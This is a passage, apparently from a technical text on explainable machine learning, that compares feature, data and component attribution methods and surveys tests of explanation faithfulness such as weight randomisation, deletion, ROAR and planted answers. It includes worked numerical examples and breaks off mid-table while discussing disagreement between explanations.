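Feature attribution and data attribution methods also share two techniques, averaging and summing along a path. SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of an input, and TRAK, a data attribution method, averages over several trained models. Integrated Gradients sums gradients along a path between two inputs. TracIn sums over the steps of training, adding up how well the gradient for a training example aligns with the gradient for the test input.

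This is a looser unity than the one Han and colleagues proved for eight feature attribution methods, which all minimise a loss of the same form. The rows also overlap, since LIME and datamodels both use perturbation. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that function approximation might unify data and component attribution too.

### A gradient as an estimate of removal

The parallel is most exact in the gradient row. Suppose one pixel, training example or component has a weight w, where w = 1 leaves it unchanged and w = 0 removes it. If F(w) is the model's output, removal lowers the output by F(1) − F(0). A linear approximation at w = 1 estimates this drop as F′(1).

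For a pixel with value xᵢ and reference value rᵢ, this slope is

(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

With a zero reference, the estimate is gradient times input. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1), it gives (4, 3), the same as occlusion, because the model is linear in each feature. The estimate fails where the output curves or levels off between the reference and the actual input, as in the one-feature network from the first section, whose gradient is zero at x = 2.

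For a training example, w is the example's weight in the training loss. Suppose that training finds the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n examples, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of that average. Removing example j then shifts the parameters by about

(1/n) · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓⱼ(θ)

where ℓⱼ is the loss on example j. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the output with respect to θ gives the estimated change in the prediction.

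A simple example is a model that predicts the average of its training values. If the values are 1, 2, 3 and 10, it predicts 4. With the loss ½(θ − y)², H is 1 and the gradient for the last example is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula estimates that removing that example changes the prediction by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the average of the other three values is 2. The estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true change, so with a thousand examples the error is only 0.1%.

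For a component, w mixes its output a on the first input with its output a′ on the second. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the replacement as

(a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

Suppose the rest of the network squares the component's output, with a = 1 and a′ = 3. The replacement raises the model's output from 1 to 9, but the estimate is 2 · 2 = 4, half the true increase of 8. As with pixels, the estimate can also miss an effect entirely where the output is flat. *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives this as the reason for a variant that averages gradients along the path between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does.

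### Influence functions in deep networks

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) found that influence-function estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a logistic regression that recognises handwritten digits. A regularised logistic regression has a single best set of parameters, which moves smoothly when the data change slightly. Deep networks don't have this guarantee, and two training runs can produce quite different parameters.

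*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) names further causes of error, including strong curvature in very deep networks and the approximations needed to compute H⁻¹ for a large model. It also found that leave-one-out retraining can give noisy results on ImageNet, a large image dataset, so a mismatch there between the influence estimate and the retraining result doesn't show which is wrong.

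*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reports that influence functions in neural networks match the proximal Bregman response function much better than they match the results of retraining. This function describes an adjustment that keeps the model close to its trained state. Influence functions can still help an engineer find influential examples, but they don't show what a retrained model would do.

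*MAGIC* (2025) removes the approximation by differentiating through the whole training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that computing such a derivative takes about as much computation as training, and describes the resulting predictions as near-perfect. These predictions apply to one run with a fixed starting point and data order, and the training procedure has to be smooth. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) points out that conventional data attribution instead predicts what a freshly initialised model would do on average. The bank could therefore use MAGIC to find out how a past loan affected its current model, but the answer might not hold for next year's model.

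Researchers often check data attribution with the linear datamodelling score, which *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also uses. They retrain the model on random subsets of the data and correlate its actual outputs with those the attribution method predicted. Correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all 25% too small, like the 1.5 above, could get a perfect score.

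### Where the parallel breaks

Occluding a feature takes one run of the model, while removing a training example requires retraining the model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that methods based on retraining typically need tens of thousands of trained models to give reliable results. TRAK needs only a few trained models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that TRAK treats each one as linear in its parameters and compresses the gradients with random projections.

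The fuller table in Zhang and colleagues' paper has an empty cell for mask learning on training data. Mask learning gives each item a number between 0 and 1, and an optimiser adjusts the numbers to preserve the model's behaviour while keeping few items. This works for features and components because the mask affects the output within a single run of the model. For training data, every step of the optimiser would have to differentiate through training.

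Zhang and colleagues treat the empty cells as openings for new work, and the derivative behind MAGIC might make it possible to fill this one, though only with a lot of computation. *Matryoshka attribution* uses 5,000 steps for some of its component masks. At one training run per step, the same procedure would take about 5,000 runs, which is too many for a large language model but no more than the most compute-intensive datamodels need.

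Components also differ from features in that removing one can change the outputs of later ones. Suppose component A outputs 0.8, component B outputs 1 − A, and the model adds the two to get 1. Removing A raises B from 0.2 to 1, so the output stays at 1. Activation patching therefore finds no effect, although A supplied most of the original output. The gradient with respect to A is also 0, so attribution patching estimates the effect of removal exactly but is still misleading about A's contribution.

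Features can also substitute for one another, as the job and the deposit did at the bank that required only one of them. But removing the job left the deposit unchanged, whereas removing A changes B. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that components need not combine linearly, so a complete account of n components would require intervening on all 2ⁿ sets of them. Training examples can be redundant too. If a fact appears in fifty documents, a model will probably still learn it when any one of them is removed, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that such redundancy lowers the performance of data attribution.

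### Gradient estimates against direct patching

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how much attribution patching differs from activation patching on 14 pairs of language model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by activation patching but 27th by attribution patching's gradient estimate.

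Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network responds to the replacement, and little of it from curvature in the component itself. Zhang and Wang correct for this by adding the next term of the Taylor series:

½ · δᵀHδ

Here δ = a′ − a, and H now holds the second derivatives of the output with respect to the component's output. In the squaring example, the term is ½ · 2 · 2² = 4, which equals the missing amount. Computing the term takes one additional backward pass.

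The correction cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6% for one model on a number-comparison task. On another task, where the replacement was too large for a single step, the correction raised the error from 22% to 47%, but splitting the replacement into five steps reduced it to 18%. Factual recall was the hardest case, with the five-step version still leaving errors between 32% and 64% on all five tasks. Integrated Gradients did about equally well on the three recall tasks where it was practical for Zhang and Wang to run it.

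A large correction relative to the original estimate also warns that the estimate may be inaccurate. In one model, a threshold of 0.3 on this ratio flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, but an engineer can patch only the flagged ones directly. The warning is less useful where the gradient is near zero because positive and negative effects cancel, or where attention is saturated. *AtP* (2024) identifies both as reasons important components are missed and proposes a separate fix for each.

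Researchers often want to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour on its own. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that find circuits. It scored every connection in a model and kept the highest-scoring ones at several circuit sizes. It then replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a second input and measured how far the result departed from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect score. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", and in another it answers multiple-choice questions.

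| How connections are scored | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Gradient estimates did far better than direct patching on Qwen-2.5, even though direct patching measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this happened because direct patching takes so long to run that they had to use fewer examples. They add that direct patching tests each connection alone, which may not predict what happens when many change together. Gradient estimates have the same weakness, so it can't explain the gap by itself. The results show that gradient estimates can be a better use of limited compute, but not that they are better than exact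 measurements of the same effects.

A 2025 competition built on the benchmark produced further gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results on a second measure, which rewards components that help the model give the correct answer. On the GPT-2 task, direct patching scored 2.30, the Integrated Gradients variant scored 1.85, and a combination of three gradient estimates and a learned mask scored 2.43.

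The learned mask in *Matryoshka attribution* has since scored highest on this measure, averaging 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method is related to gradient attribution, because its expected scores after one step of ordinary gradient descent equal those of Integrated Gradients, apart from a constant shift and a weighting of the path. Its lead calls for some caution because a score above 1 can mean that the circuit favours the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. The paper criticises the measure for this and for giving most of its weight to large circuits. On the paper's alternative measure, which rewards small circuits, the method scores higher than Integrated Gradients in some settings and slightly lower in others.

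Gradient estimates don't always find a usable circuit. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of why language models make mistakes with balanced parentheses, tried them first but got circuits that did not reproduce the behaviour well enough, so it used activation patching instead. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) cautions that even accurate estimates of single components' effects do not imply a faithful circuit, so anyone who reports a circuit should run it as a whole to check that it reproduces the behaviour.

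### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different decision, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £4,000 higher". A common way to find one is to search for the input c that minimises

loss(f(c), desired output) + λ · distance(c, x)

The first part pushes the model's output towards the other decision, and the second keeps the change small. A method called DiCE looks for several counterfactuals at once and adds a reward for differences between them.

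In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) connect counterfactual explanations to attributions through the necessity and sufficiency of a feature's value. The value is necessary to the extent that changing it alone changes the decision, and sufficient to the extent that keeping it fixed preserves the decision while all other features vary.

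In one of their examples, a model outputs 1 if 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5. Both features lie between 0 and 1, and the input is (1, 1). If the new values are spread evenly over that range, the two measures are:

| | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Feature 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Lowering feature 1 alone below 0.89 reverses the decision. If feature 1 stays at 1, lowering feature 2 below 0.5 also reverses it, even though an attribution based on the coefficients would make feature 2 look minor.

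SHAP reflects both sufficiency and necessity. When features are either present or absent, what a feature adds on its own reflects sufficiency, and what the output loses without it reflects necessity. With two features, the Shapley value is the average of these two amounts. Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactuals capture necessity while LIME and SHAP lean towards sufficiency, which oversimplifies SHAP.

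They then tested the top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on three income and credit datasets, using 200 inputs from each. To measure whether a feature was necessary, they searched for counterfactuals that changed only that feature. In the German-Credit dataset, which has 20 features, changing any one of the top three alone changed the prediction less than 50% of the time, and in many cases less than 30%. Allowing changes to all the features outside the top three changed the prediction almost every time, though that search could use 17 features instead of one.

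To measure sufficiency, they fixed a top-ranked feature and let the search change all the others. On two of the datasets, the search reversed the decision almost every time, so sufficiency was close to zero. This test is much stricter than the definition, because a search needs to find only a few exceptions. In the example above, feature 1 preserves the decision half of the time, but a search could always find a value of feature 2 that reverses it, so the measured sufficiency would be zero.

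The third dataset, from LendingClub, has one dominant feature, a loan grade that the company assigns. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. Changing the grade alone could almost always produce one counterfactual, but even here the grade's sufficiency stayed below 20%.

To compare the methods, Mothilal and colleagues scored each feature by how often the counterfactuals changed it. These scores correlated well with those of LIME and SHAP on LendingClub, where every method identified grade as important. On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of either attribution method was below 0.25 and became negative with more counterfactuals. For 98% of the inputs, DiCE's two most important features were ones LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average.

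This disagreement comes partly from DiCE's reward for variety, which pushes it towards features that other counterfactuals have not used. On the same data, a simpler search without that reward agreed moderately with LIME and SHAP, and less with DiCE. The choice of search can therefore matter as much as the choice between a counterfactual and an attribution.

The differences were larger in a hospital dataset with more than 200 features, where the model predicted whether a patient would be admitted. DiCE gave the most importance to triage measurements, LIME to the patient's main complaint and SHAP to demographic features. With that many features, a single one is unlikely to be necessary or sufficient for a prediction. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) therefore assesses the necessity and sufficiency of sets of features, which can reveal interactions that a ranking of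 single features leaves out.

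## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model does. For the same credit application, DiCE and LIME can rank almost opposite features at the top, and the rankings alone don't show which method describes the model better. Nobody has a list of correct attributions for a large network, so each test of faithfulness checks for some property that a faithful explanation should have.

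*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more precisely, for a given family of input changes and a given tolerance. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of those changes within the tolerance. The definition also requires validity, meaning that the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. For the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at (2, 1), occlusion's attributions (4, 3) are faithful to removing either feature alone but not to removing both, because their sum, 7, overstates the joint effect by 2.

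### Arithmetic checks

The check that needs the least computation is to add up the attributions. If a method satisfies completeness, the total must equal f(x) − f(r). Integrated Gradients approximates an integral with a sum, so a discrepancy can mean that the sum used too few steps. In the two-feature example, evaluating the gradient at the end of each of n equal steps gives attributions of (3 + 1/n, 2 + 1/n). The total is 5.2 with 10 steps and 5.04 with 50, while the correct total is 5.

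A discrepancy that doesn't shrink as the steps increase suggests a bug. For example, software that explains "the predicted class" might switch classes partway along the path. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026), a comparison of attribution methods for tables, avoids this by using the class predicted at x for the whole path. Another check is to run the software on a linear model, where the right output can be worked out by hand.

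Passing these checks shows little about how a method divides the total, since attributions of (1005, −1000) add up to 5 just as (3, 2) do. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness but did poorly in a removal test on small images. A plain gradient isn't designed to satisfy completeness, so it is not a fault if its values don't add up to the total.

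### Randomising the network's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that needs only a copy of the network. The checker replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputes the saliency map after each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. In a related test, the checker trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compares the two networks' maps.

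In the 2018 results, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the absolute values still correlated with those of the original maps. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers became random. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. If every weight in a linear model is +1 or −1, gradient times input has the same absolute values as the image, whatever the signs of the weights, so displaying only absolute values would show the image and nothing about the model.

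The outcome also depends on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight it. They built tasks where the right maps for the two networks would differ. In one, each picture contained an object from a relevant class beside an object from an irrelevant class. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant object for the trained network, and both objects for the random one. The paper gives example maps instead of scores over a dataset, so it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not how reliably it does. This result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' finding that these maps barely change from one class to another.

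*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) raises the more fundamental objection that pure noise gets a nearly perfect score. The usual similarity measure depends on the covariance between two maps, and independent noise maps have none, so the test favours noisy methods such as the gradient.

They also object that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If the output of those layers doesn't depend on a patch of sky, the model's output can't depend on it either, whatever the weights above. A faithful map should then leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation, so some similarity between the maps is correct. Binder and several co-authors helped to develop LRP, and some variants of LRP do badly in this test, but the argument about noise is a theorem that others can check.

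A failed randomisation test is a reason to examine a method more closely on the task at hand. A pass shows only that the map changes when the weights change, and a method that produced random noise would also pass.

### Deleting and inserting features

A deletion test checks whether the features at the top of a ranking affect the model's output. It removes features from the highest attribution to the lowest and plots the output after each removal. The output should fall quickly if the ranking is good, so a smaller area under the curve counts as better.

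The model 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ outputs 12 at (1, 2, 5). The gradient is (3, 2, 1), which ranks feature 1 first, but gradient times input is (3, 4, 5), which ranks feature 3 first. The table shows two versions of the test. In one, the checker sets features to zero and records the output. In the other, she adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to them and records the typical (root mean square) change in the output.

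| Features altered | Output with zeros, gradient's order | Output with zeros, gradient times input's order | Change with noise, gradient's order | Change with noise, gradient times input's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

When zeros replace the deleted features, gradient times input scores better than the gradient because its curve has a lower average height (5.3 against 6.7). The gradient scores better with noise, because replacing features in its order changes the output sooner. Han and colleagues found the same reversal on two real datasets. A deletion score should therefore be reported with the replacement used, and the replacement should match the changes the user cares about.

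An insertion test starts from the reference input and adds features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. Insertion and deletion always agree for a linear model, but they can disagree when features substitute for each other. At the bank that approves anyone with a job or a deposit, deleting the job from an application that has both doesn't change the decision, but adding it to an empty application leads to approval. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes the same problem for models that classify graphs, where either of two patterns can be enough to put a graph in a class.

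Researchers who work with text often remove all the selected words at once. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives the two standard formulas, where f is the probability of the correct class:

comprehensiveness = f(all words) − f(all words except the selected ones)

sufficiency = f(all words) − f(selected words only)

A good selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some papers reverse the scales, so readers need the formula to interpret either number. For instance, *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures sufficiency by how much of the original output remains, so high values are good.

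A feature ranking fails a deletion test if it does no better than a random order. But the model's output can also fall steeply because deleting features creates an input unlike anything in the training data, so a steep fall doesn't prove that the deleted features mattered.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large that reaction can be. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, a standard image network's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network couldn't use it.

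Hooker and colleagues therefore retrain the network in their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). They compute an importance map for every training and test image, replace the top 10% of pixels in each image, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. They repeat this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of pixels. The better the map, the lower the new network's accuracy should be. The test takes a lot of computation, since they trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all.

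The gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random order, and SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. One averages the squared gradients over the noisy copies, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients. The average squared gradient equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two variants give nearly the same result when the mean gradient is small, as it was for many images.

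Retraining creates another problem because the new network isn't the one the user wanted explained. Suppose a table contains the same column twice and the model uses only the first copy. A faithful attribution ranks that copy first, but removing it doesn't lower a retrained model's accuracy, because the new model can use the other copy. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone. Removing features can also add information. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if a map traces the outline of a dog, the network can use the shape of the gap to identify the dog.

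*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, updated 2026) shows that a map can score better while containing less information about the model. In its counterexample, an image has two pixels, each 0 or 1 at random, and the label equals pixel 1. One map ranks pixel 1 first for some models and pixel 2 first for others, so it reveals something about the model. Removing its top pixel leaves the label readable half of the time. Another map always ranks pixel 1 first, so it reveals nothing about the model. But removing its top pixel always makes the label unreadable, so it gets the better score.

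On photographs, the bias favours blurry maps, because compact holes destroy more of an object than scattered ones. On a dataset of bird species, a retrained network was 71% accurate after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same total area was removed. Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score under ROAD, a 2022 successor designed to reduce such distortions, in 78 of 81. These counts include very small differences, and the comparisons share three datasets, but the direction is consistent.

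This bias may account for part of the 2018 ranking. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the two top-ranked methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its own maps matched Grad-CAM's results after smoothing. Anyone who uses ROAR should therefore also score random rectangles and a blurred copy of each map. If the blurred copy scores better than the original, smoothness could explain the difference between two methods.

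### Planting the answer

Another approach is to generate data from a known rule, train a model on it, and see whether the attributions go to the features in the rule. If a method gives much credit to features outside the rule, that is good evidence against the method only if the model learned the rule and nothing else. High accuracy on new data makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, since the model might combine the rule with some memorised noise.

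The planted answer also depends on how its designer defines importance. For a linear rule, the designer can use the weights as the correct answer, which favours the gradient, or each weight times its feature's value, which favours gradient times input. Chaszczewicz adds that a method that works on planted data may not work on the user's real dataset.

### Suppressor variables

Planted data can also include a suppressor variable, which has no association with the label by itself but helps the model predict it. The noise-only sensor described earlier is an example.

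Suppose the label z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One sensor records x₁ = z + η and another records x₂ = η, where η is normal noise with a standard deviation of 3. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the label every time. Using x₂ alone is no better than guessing, and x₁ alone gives the right label only 63% of the time.

If z = 1 and η = 3, the input is (4, 3) and gradient times input gives (4, −3). The suppressor's attribution is almost as large in magnitude as that of the sensor that carries the signal. A deletion test supports this, because setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 4. Retraining without x₂ also supports it, because accuracy falls from 100% to 63%. Both tests correctly show that the model relies on x₂, but they don't show that x₂ alone has no association with the label.

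In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe what can happen when someone mistakes a suppressor for a shortcut. A model might use a watermark only to subtract it from the picture underneath, and an engineer who tried to correct this could make the model less accurate. A model that predicts reoffending might use race only to remove the influence of race from other features. An attribution alone isn't enough to distinguish these uses from a harmful shortcut.

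Testing each feature separately for association with the label helps identify suppressors, which show none. But features that matter only in combination also show none. For example, if the label is 1 exactly when two random binary features differ, the two features together determine the label, even though neither is associated with it on its own.

The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to argue for retraining appears to contain suppressors. Four of its 16 features carry a weak signal, and all 16 share a much stronger noise term. A least-squares model can use the other 12 to cancel that noise. When Hooker and colleagues deleted those 12 first without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which they took as a flaw in the deletion test. When they retrained, accuracy held until they started deleting the four informative features, presumably because those four can cancel the noise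 among themselves. On this reading, the deletion test correctly identified the features the original model used, and ROAR the features that carried information about the label.

### Watermarks and image filters

In 2019, researchers found that LRP maps for a classifier of horses and cars highlighted a photographer's watermark, which occurred mostly in one class. Many people took this as proof that attribution maps can expose shortcuts. In February 2026, Clark and colleagues tested whether such maps would highlight a watermark even if it were not associated with one class.

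They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. A translucent logo appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images in the confounded version, on half of each in the balanced version, and on none in the third. They split the data in five ways and trained five convolutional networks per split on each version. The networks trained on the confounded version learned to use the logo as a shortcut. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog image gets a higher dog score than a random cat image, was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones.

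Clark and colleagues then explained every test image with and without the watermark. They used five methods, including Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from gradients. For comparison, they also treated the raw image and the output of an edge detector called the Laplace filter as importance maps, although neither involves a network. They divided the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image.

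This ratio was typically about 1 without the watermark and 2 with it, regardless of how the network was trained. The table shows what percentage of the ratio's variation each factor explained.

| Map | Watermark present or absent | Training data, all three versions | Training data, confounded or balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeconvNet | 45 | 31 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 64 | 11 | 2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 10 | 2 |
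| ε-LRP | 67 | 8 | 3 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 15 | 3 |
| Laplace filter | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw image | 51 | 0 | 0 |

The last column matters most for finding shortcuts, because only the confounded networks were trained on data in which the watermark was correlated with a class. The larger numbers in the middle column come mainly from the networks trained without watermarks, whose maps gave the watermark the most importance. Clark and colleagues conclude that how much a structure stands out in the image (its salience) affects the maps far more than how useful it is for the task.

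A second experiment, with 30,000 images of animals and vehicles, some made lighter or darker, gave similar results. All the methods except DeconvNet assigned more importance to the lightness channel in lighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

Part of the effect depends on how the software encodes colour. When Clark and colleagues reversed the code so that 0 meant white, the networks classified about as well as before. But Gradient SHAP and ε-LRP now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and so did Integrated Gradients for two of the three training sets. We would expect this from methods that multiply by the input or by its distance from a zero reference, because light pixels have values near zero under the reversed code. DeconvNet and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked area more importance.

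The study is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't by itself show that a network uses it as a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that the maps are unfaithful, because it compares them with how useful the watermark is for the task, not with how much it affects the output. Networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean images and 0.85 on confounded ones, so the watermark did affect their outputs, and a faithful map should give it some importance. The balanced networks scored 0.89 on all three test sets, which makes it harder to justify why their maps emphasize the watermark.

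Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which discards the signs that separated trained networks from random ones in the 2018 tests. They used one network architecture and the software's default settings. A user who suspects that a watermark affects the network's output can check more directly by running the network on the image with and without the watermark and comparing the outputs.

### Comparisons on tables

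Katakam's 2026 benchmark for tabular data combines planted answers with retraining. It has three artificial tasks, each with 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label. One task is linear, one is nonlinear and one consists mostly of interactions. The table below gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the planted ones, where 1 means identical feature rankings. Its last two columns give the area under the accuracy curve for ROAR on real income and credit card default data, where lower is better.

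| Method | Linear | Nonlinear | Interactions | ROAR, income | ROAR, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.401 | 0.379 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.397 | 0.376 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.394 | 0.381 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.394 | 0.383 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.395 | 0.374 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is gradient times input with a filter that keeps the directions in which the model's gradients are consistently large across the training data. Among the established methods, LIME did best on the linear task and SHAP did best on the other two. Two other measures, the overlap between the top features and the share of credit given to irrelevant features, produced nearly the same rankings.

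The planted results and the ROAR results disagreed. LIME came last on both nonlinear planted tasks but first on the credit data under ROAR, while AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. The differences under ROAR were at most 0.01, too small to support a choice of method. ROAR also tested something different from the planted tasks, a single feature ranking for the whole dataset, because Katakam averaged the attributions before removing features.

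The planted answer favours AGOP-IxG because Katakam defines that answer as the size of the gradient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is close to what AGOP-IxG computes. On the nonlinear and interaction tasks, the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contained deliberate noise, so they must have memorised some of these labels and may have used irrelevant features to do it. A map that marks those features as important could be faithful to the network and still score lower.

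### Comparisons on images

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Older results for image networks show how much the tests can disagree. In the occlusion test, Binder and colleagues replaced image patches with blurred ones and measured the effect on the class score.

| Method | Weight randomisation, 2018 | Blurred occlusion, 2022 | ROAR, 2018 to 2021 |
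|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed | Behind guided backpropagation and LRP | Worse than random |
| Integrated Gradients | Passed only with signs kept | Behind guided backpropagation and LRP | Worse than random |
| Guided backpropagation | Failed | Ahead of the gradient and Integrated Gradients | Worse than random |
| Grad-CAM | Passed | Not reported | Among the best on small images |

Grad-CAM has the most consistent record here, but its maps are smooth, and smooth maps score better on ROAR. When Song and colleagues blurred Grad-CAM maps further, the results were inconclusive. The image studies from 2026 mostly cast doubt on these rankings rather than establish new ones. An engineer with a particular network can learn more by testing a few methods on it, using the kind of change she cares about, than by reading a published ranking.

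### Comparisons on language models

For language models, recent comparisons rely mostly on deletion. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applied its graph-based approach to five existing attribution methods and compared each with its ordinary version. It used two open models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and 500 examples from two question-answering datasets. The graph version scored better in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average, and scored 16% better on average on mathematics problems. Two measures agreed every time, but both assume that removing highly rated input makes the original answer less likely, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

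Some tests for text remove each word in proportion to its score, which can favour a method because its scores are large. If a test deletes each word with a probability equal to its score, a 20-word prompt loses ten words on average when the scores add up to 10, but only four when they add up to 4. The larger scores do more damage even if both sets rank the words in the same order. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) therefore adjusts for how much information each method is expected to remove.

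Validity is also hard to achieve because few models are trained on prompts with large parts missing. Computing gradients doesn't require unfamiliar prompts, but gradients measure the effect of tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word, and this may not predict the effect of deleting the word.

A language model can also restore what the checker deletes. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* tested attributions on short biographies and found that comprehensiveness is limited because a model can produce plausible text from memory. If the checker deletes the sentence that gives a famous physicist's birthplace, the model may still state her birthplace correctly, and the test will wrongly suggest that the sentence had no influence. A checker can reduce this problem by writing prompts about invented people, whose details the model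 can get only from the prompt.

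## Finding out why two explanations disagree

Suppose the bank explains one refusal with two methods, and SHAP ranks the applicant's income first while LIME ranks her debts first. One of the results may be noisy and change if the same method is run again. The methods may also measure different quantities, and both rankings can then be correct. If the explanations date from different months, the bank may have retrained its model, and the new model may rely on different features. An engineer can check these possibilities in that order, since there is little point in interpreting numbers that change from run to run, or in retraining a model to settle a difference in definitions.

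### How people notice and settle disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). All of them worked at American technology and financial companies and used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and twenty-one had often found that the explanations disagreed.

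The interviewees typically looked at the top five to ten features and cared about which features these were, their order and their signs. Sixteen also checked the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score. Twenty-four thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable, so Krishna and colleagues built six measures from ranks and signs alone.

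To see how the measures differ, suppose two explanations of a loan decision give these attributions:

| | Income | Debts | Age | Savings | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | +5 | −4 | +3 | +2 | +1 |
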